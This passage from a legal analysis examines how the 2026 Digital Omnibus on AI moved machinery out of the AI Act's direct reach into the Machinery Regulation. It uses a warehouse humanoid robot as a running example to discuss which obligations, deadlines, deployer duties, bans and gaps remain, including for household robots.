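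But the same law took this right away from robot makers. Under the amended Article 2(2), Article 25(4) does not apply to high-risk AI in machinery, so the humanoid's maker can't use it even for the person-detector. The Digital Omnibus also lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission must carry over into the Machinery Regulation, and Article 25 is not among them.

The loss is greatest for makers that build on free models. Article 53 exempts providers of free and open-source models from the duty to inform companies that build on them, unless the model has systemic risk. Article 25(4) also has an open-source exemption, but it does not cover general-purpose models. Article 25(4) was therefore the provision that could have obliged the developer of a free general-purpose model without systemic risk to help the maker.

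A robot maker can still ask for test access, failure data and notice of updates in its contract with the model's supplier. A large manufacturer may get them, but a small one will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms. Those terms may rule out safety-critical uses, as Google DeepMind's terms do for its planner.

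## The 2026 amendment and what it leaves uncovered

Annex I to the AI Act contains two lists of product laws. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, such as toys and lifts, alongside the product law. For products under Section B, such as aircraft, the EU has to write matching requirements into the product law instead. Machinery was in Section A until the Digital Omnibus on AI moved it to Section B.

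### How machinery changed lists

The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025. According to Cooley, companies and member states had complained that the standards they needed for the high-risk duties weren't ready. The proposal would have amended the AI Act and the civil aviation regulation, but not the Machinery Regulation. Governments were discussing a compromise text in February 2026 that still named only those two laws in its title, as reproduced in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026).

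Parliament and Germany pushed for more. According to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*, Parliament wanted to move 12 product laws out of the AI Act's direct reach, and moving machinery was a key German demand. Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised German chief executives in April that he would try to free industrial AI from a regulatory "straightjacket", according to Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*.

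Köver (2026) reports in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* that the talks broke down at the end of April over AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. The negotiators had little time because the first high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August. They reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours, and the Council accepted the move only for machinery. Arba Kokalari, Parliament's lead negotiator, denied that this was a concession only to Germany, since many European companies had complained about confusing rules for machines. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July.

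### Overlap, cost and delay

Industry argued mainly that machine makers would have to do the same work twice. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a technology trade association statement, estimates that a typical small or medium-sized firm would save up to €600,000 in the first year by avoiding a double conformity assessment. Calling the assessment double is misleading, because the AI Act had already made its requirements part of the assessment under machinery law.

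*Q A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026), a paper by the German electrical industry association ZVEI, cites Commission estimates of up to €319,000 in extra costs for one high-risk product, or €23,850 to €40,400 if the firm can reuse existing systems, such as those for risk management. ZVEI expects the true costs to be higher. But these figures estimate the cost of the AI Act rather than the cost of its overlap with the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must now carry most of the same requirements over into the Machinery Regulation, so manufacturers will probably face much of this expense anyway.

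industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial trade unions, asked for evidence that machinery's place in Section A was a disproportionate burden, and the industry figures don't really supply it. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) called the move unnecessary because the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication, in a statement republished by its Estonian member as EAKL's *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026). The omnibus partly supports the ETUC. In Recital 37, legislators describe the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them", and they cite three articles that let firms build AI checks into existing procedures. Five recitals later, they justify moving machinery because the two laws "might lead to overlaps".

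The move reduces some administrative work. Notified bodies approved under Section A laws must apply for a separate designation under the AI Act by January 2028, but bodies that assess only machinery no longer need one. VDMA, the German machine builders' association, wanted the move but complained that the negotiators were attaching complicated new provisions to it. It preferred the original rules to a halfway solution.

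The unions' other complaint, made by ETUC leaders in Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, is that AI safeguards for machinery may have to wait until August 2028. Makers of lifts and toys have the same date, however, because the omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for all these products by a year. But the requirements for lifts already exist and will start automatically, while the Commission still has to write those for machines.

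The consumer organisation BEUC also warned of loopholes. According to Köver, it was concerned that the Commission could later remove more AI systems from the Act without new legislation. That power covers only Section A products, so it no longer applies to machinery, and the Commission may use it only where the product law protects people at least as well as the Act does.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026), by contrast, thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and she calls the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". That description fits the new deadlines better than the machinery changes, because for machinery the omnibus changed which law contains the requirements.

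### What applies to a robot maker, and when

Under the amended Article 2(2) of the AI Act, only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. Article 6(1) contains the test for whether AI is high-risk. Article 60a lets member states allow tests in real conditions before sale, so a country could permit a trial of the humanoid in a working warehouse under a plan agreed with the authorities. Articles 102 to 112 mostly amend other EU laws, but also cover systems already on the market and reviews of the Act. Three articles on regulatory sandboxes (supervised programmes for testing new AI) will also apply once the Machinery Regulation contains the high-risk requirements.

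A new paragraph in Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation obliges the Commission to add those requirements to Annex III by delegated act. They must reflect Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which covers risk management, training data, technical documentation, logs, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also reflect Article 17 on quality management, Article 19 on keeping logs, Article 72 on monitoring after sale and Article 73 on reporting serious incidents. All this must apply by 2 August 2028.

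The Commission has to ensure protection "consistent" with the AI Act, but it doesn't have to copy the Act's wording. Some of the drafting will be awkward because Annex III sets requirements for how makers design and build machines, whereas quality management and incident reporting are company activities. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, concludes that the reform's effectiveness will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

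The text provides no fallback if the Commission is late in adopting a delegated act. Article 2(2) already excludes the AI Act's high-risk duties, whether or not a delegated act exists, so a delay would leave the humanoid's detector under the current Annex III. Parliament or the Council can also block a delegated act within two months, or four if either extends the period.

In August 2026, EUROGIP reported that the delegated act was still to come and that there were no harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, a new paragraph in Article 20 lets makers use the AI Act's standards. A high-risk system that follows them is presumed to meet Annex III "as regards high-risk AI systems". This may not help much at first, because the AI Act's own standards are late, which legislators gave as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties, and Annex III doesn't yet contain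 requirements specifically for high-risk AI systems. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, advise makers without harmonised standards to base their risk assessments on current technical standards, and to consider the state of science and technology to limit their liability.

The old Machinery Directive still governs the humanoid in December 2026, and the Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* stresses that the omnibus did not change that date. The carried-over AI requirements follow by August 2028. The duties of general-purpose model providers apply throughout, because Article 2(2) limits the rules for AI systems, not those for models.

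Machine makers could end up worse off than makers of Section A products in one respect. If a lift maker sells one unit of a design containing high-risk AI before August 2028, Article 111 of the AI Act lets it keep selling that design unchanged without meeting the new duties. This grace period does not cover requirements under the Machinery Regulation. Unless the Commission writes a similar one into the delegated act, every humanoid sold after the new requirements start would have to meet them, however old the design.

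### The model that chooses the movements

The omnibus makes it clearer that the humanoid's vision-language-action model is a safety component. Under the amended Article 3(14), a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. New Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of such things as automation and convenience, but Article 6(1b) overrides this exclusion for any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The exclusion therefore doesn't cover the humanoid's model, even though its task is moving boxes, because a failure could swing a metal arm into a worker. Cooley similarly reads the change as relief for AI that only assists users or improves performance and whose failure poses no such risk.

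AI in a machine still counts as high-risk only if the machine requires third-party assessment, and few machines do. industriAll Europe points out that the 2023 negotiations cut the number of machinery categories subject to this assessment from 25 to six. Suppose the maker replaces the humanoid's trained person-detector with a laser scanner that involves no learning. The humanoid then falls into none of the six categories, so its movement model isn't high-risk. The Commission's new power covers only high-risk AI, so the delegated act can't impose the carried-over requirements on the model either. The model, which controls where the arm goes, would be subject to no specific rules on training data or robustness.

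If the maker keeps the trained detector, the omnibus gives some new support to the argument that the detector makes the movement model high-risk too. Recital 20 restates the test as whether "that product" requires third-party assessment. New Article 6(1c) disregards such an assessment only where the product needs it solely for reasons other than health and safety, and an assessment required because of a person-detector is plainly for health and safety. The narrow wording of the machinery list still supports the opposite reading, and either interpretation could win. If the argument succeeds, a maker could take its movement model out of the strict rules by buying a different sensor.

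The Machinery Regulation's rules on control systems still cover the movement model, but those rules are general, and the maker can usually check its own compliance. If the Commission used its existing power to add such robots to the list of machines that need outside assessment, the model would become high-risk, and the new AI requirements would have to cover it. That power runs until July 2028 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

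### Duties of the company that uses the robot

The list of provisions to carry over omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which sets duties for deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. Under Article 26, the warehouse would have had to assign competent people to oversee the detector, monitor how it worked, keep its logs, and inform workers and their representatives before introducing it. The Commission probably can't restore these duties by delegated act, because its power is to amend Annex III, which sets requirements for how makers build machines.

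Other omissions matter less. The Machinery Regulation sets its own duties for importers and distributors and has its own rules on withdrawing unsafe products. The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment never applied to systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a product.

Requirements that protect rights as well as safety have a less certain future. The AI Act, for example, makes providers look for bias in their training data. The Commission can clearly carry this requirement over for a detector that recognises some workers less reliably because of their skin colour, since those workers could get hurt. Its power to add "health and safety requirements" less clearly covers bias that injures nobody.

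EU workplace safety law fills part of the gap by requiring employers to assess risks and train staff whatever equipment they use. The AI Act also still applies in full to some software around the robot. A system that assigns tasks to workers according to their behaviour is high-risk because of its use in employment, not because it is part of a machine, so Article 2(2) doesn't exempt it. Its deployer will have duties from 2 December 2027. The AI Act would therefore require the warehouse to tell its staff about the software that allocates their work, but not about the network meant to stop the robot from hitting them.

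### Whether the bans and transparency duties still apply

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices, such as inferring workers' emotions, and Article 50 requires, among other things, that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. Neither article is on the list in Article 2(2), so high-risk AI in machinery is exempt from both if "only" is read literally. Article 2(2) doesn't limit the rules for AI that isn't high-risk. The robot's less dangerous software would then have to comply with more of the Act than its detector would.

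The Council's announcement of the final vote, published on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) as *Artificial Intelligence*, fits the literal reading. It describes machinery products as exempt from "direct applicability of the AI act" and makes no exception for the bans. Legislators also left Article 5 off the list in Article 2(2), even though they rewrote that paragraph in the same law that added two new bans to Article 5.

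But "only" can't exclude everything that the list omits. The list also omits Article 3, and nobody can apply Article 6(1) without its definitions of an AI system and a safety component. Article 111 is on the list, and its rule for high-risk systems already on the market applies without prejudice to the bans, which suggests that legislators assumed the bans covered such systems. Freshfields' *Embodied AI decoded #1* (2026) treats the transparency duties as applying to robots whether or not they are high-risk. This is weak support, because it doesn't discuss Article 2(2) and still places machinery under the high-risk regime.

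Article 2(2) is more sensibly read as removing the high-risk duties but leaving the bans and transparency duties in place, though the text is inconclusive. The question may not arise for some time, because Article 6(1) doesn't apply to AI in products until August 2028, and until then arguably no detector is "classified" as high-risk.

The practical stakes also seem small in a warehouse. The ban on emotion recognition at work has an exception for safety reasons, which would cover many systems that qualify as safety components. Article 50 doesn't require telling workers that they are interacting with an AI when this is obvious, as it usually would be with a talking humanoid robot. The stakes would be higher if a care robot manipulated a confused patient.

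### Robots in the home

The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner probably fits this exclusion. A humanoid that folds laundry and loads the dishwasher might fit too, although a machine with so many uses arguably isn't an appliance. Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026) assumes that the Machinery Regulation covers consumer robots, including domestic cleaning devices, so not all practitioners treat the exclusion as obvious.

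If a home humanoid is excluded, the delegated act won't apply to it. The AI Act doesn't appear to fill the gap, even though a robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment and the Radio Equipment Directive is still in Section A. Makers can assess the ordinary safety of radio equipment themselves. They may need a notified body for other reasons, such as the use of the radio spectrum, but Article 6(1c) now excludes outside assessments required solely for such reasons. On this reading of the text, even the home humanoid's person-detector would not be high-risk, and its maker would have to meet neither the AI Act's high-risk requirements nor the Machinery Regulation's rules for learning machines.

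The same robot could therefore face stricter AI rules among trained warehouse staff than among small children. Its maker would still have to meet the safety objectives of radio equipment law, and the AI Act's bans and transparency duties would apply without the doubt about "only". Osborne Clarke also lists the General Product Safety Regulation, which requires makers to monitor consumer products and correct dangers, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers security updates. The revised Product Liability Directive, for products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes it easier for injured people to prove a defect. The Directive gives the maker a financial reason to test the robot's model carefully, but doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the model before a family buys the robot.
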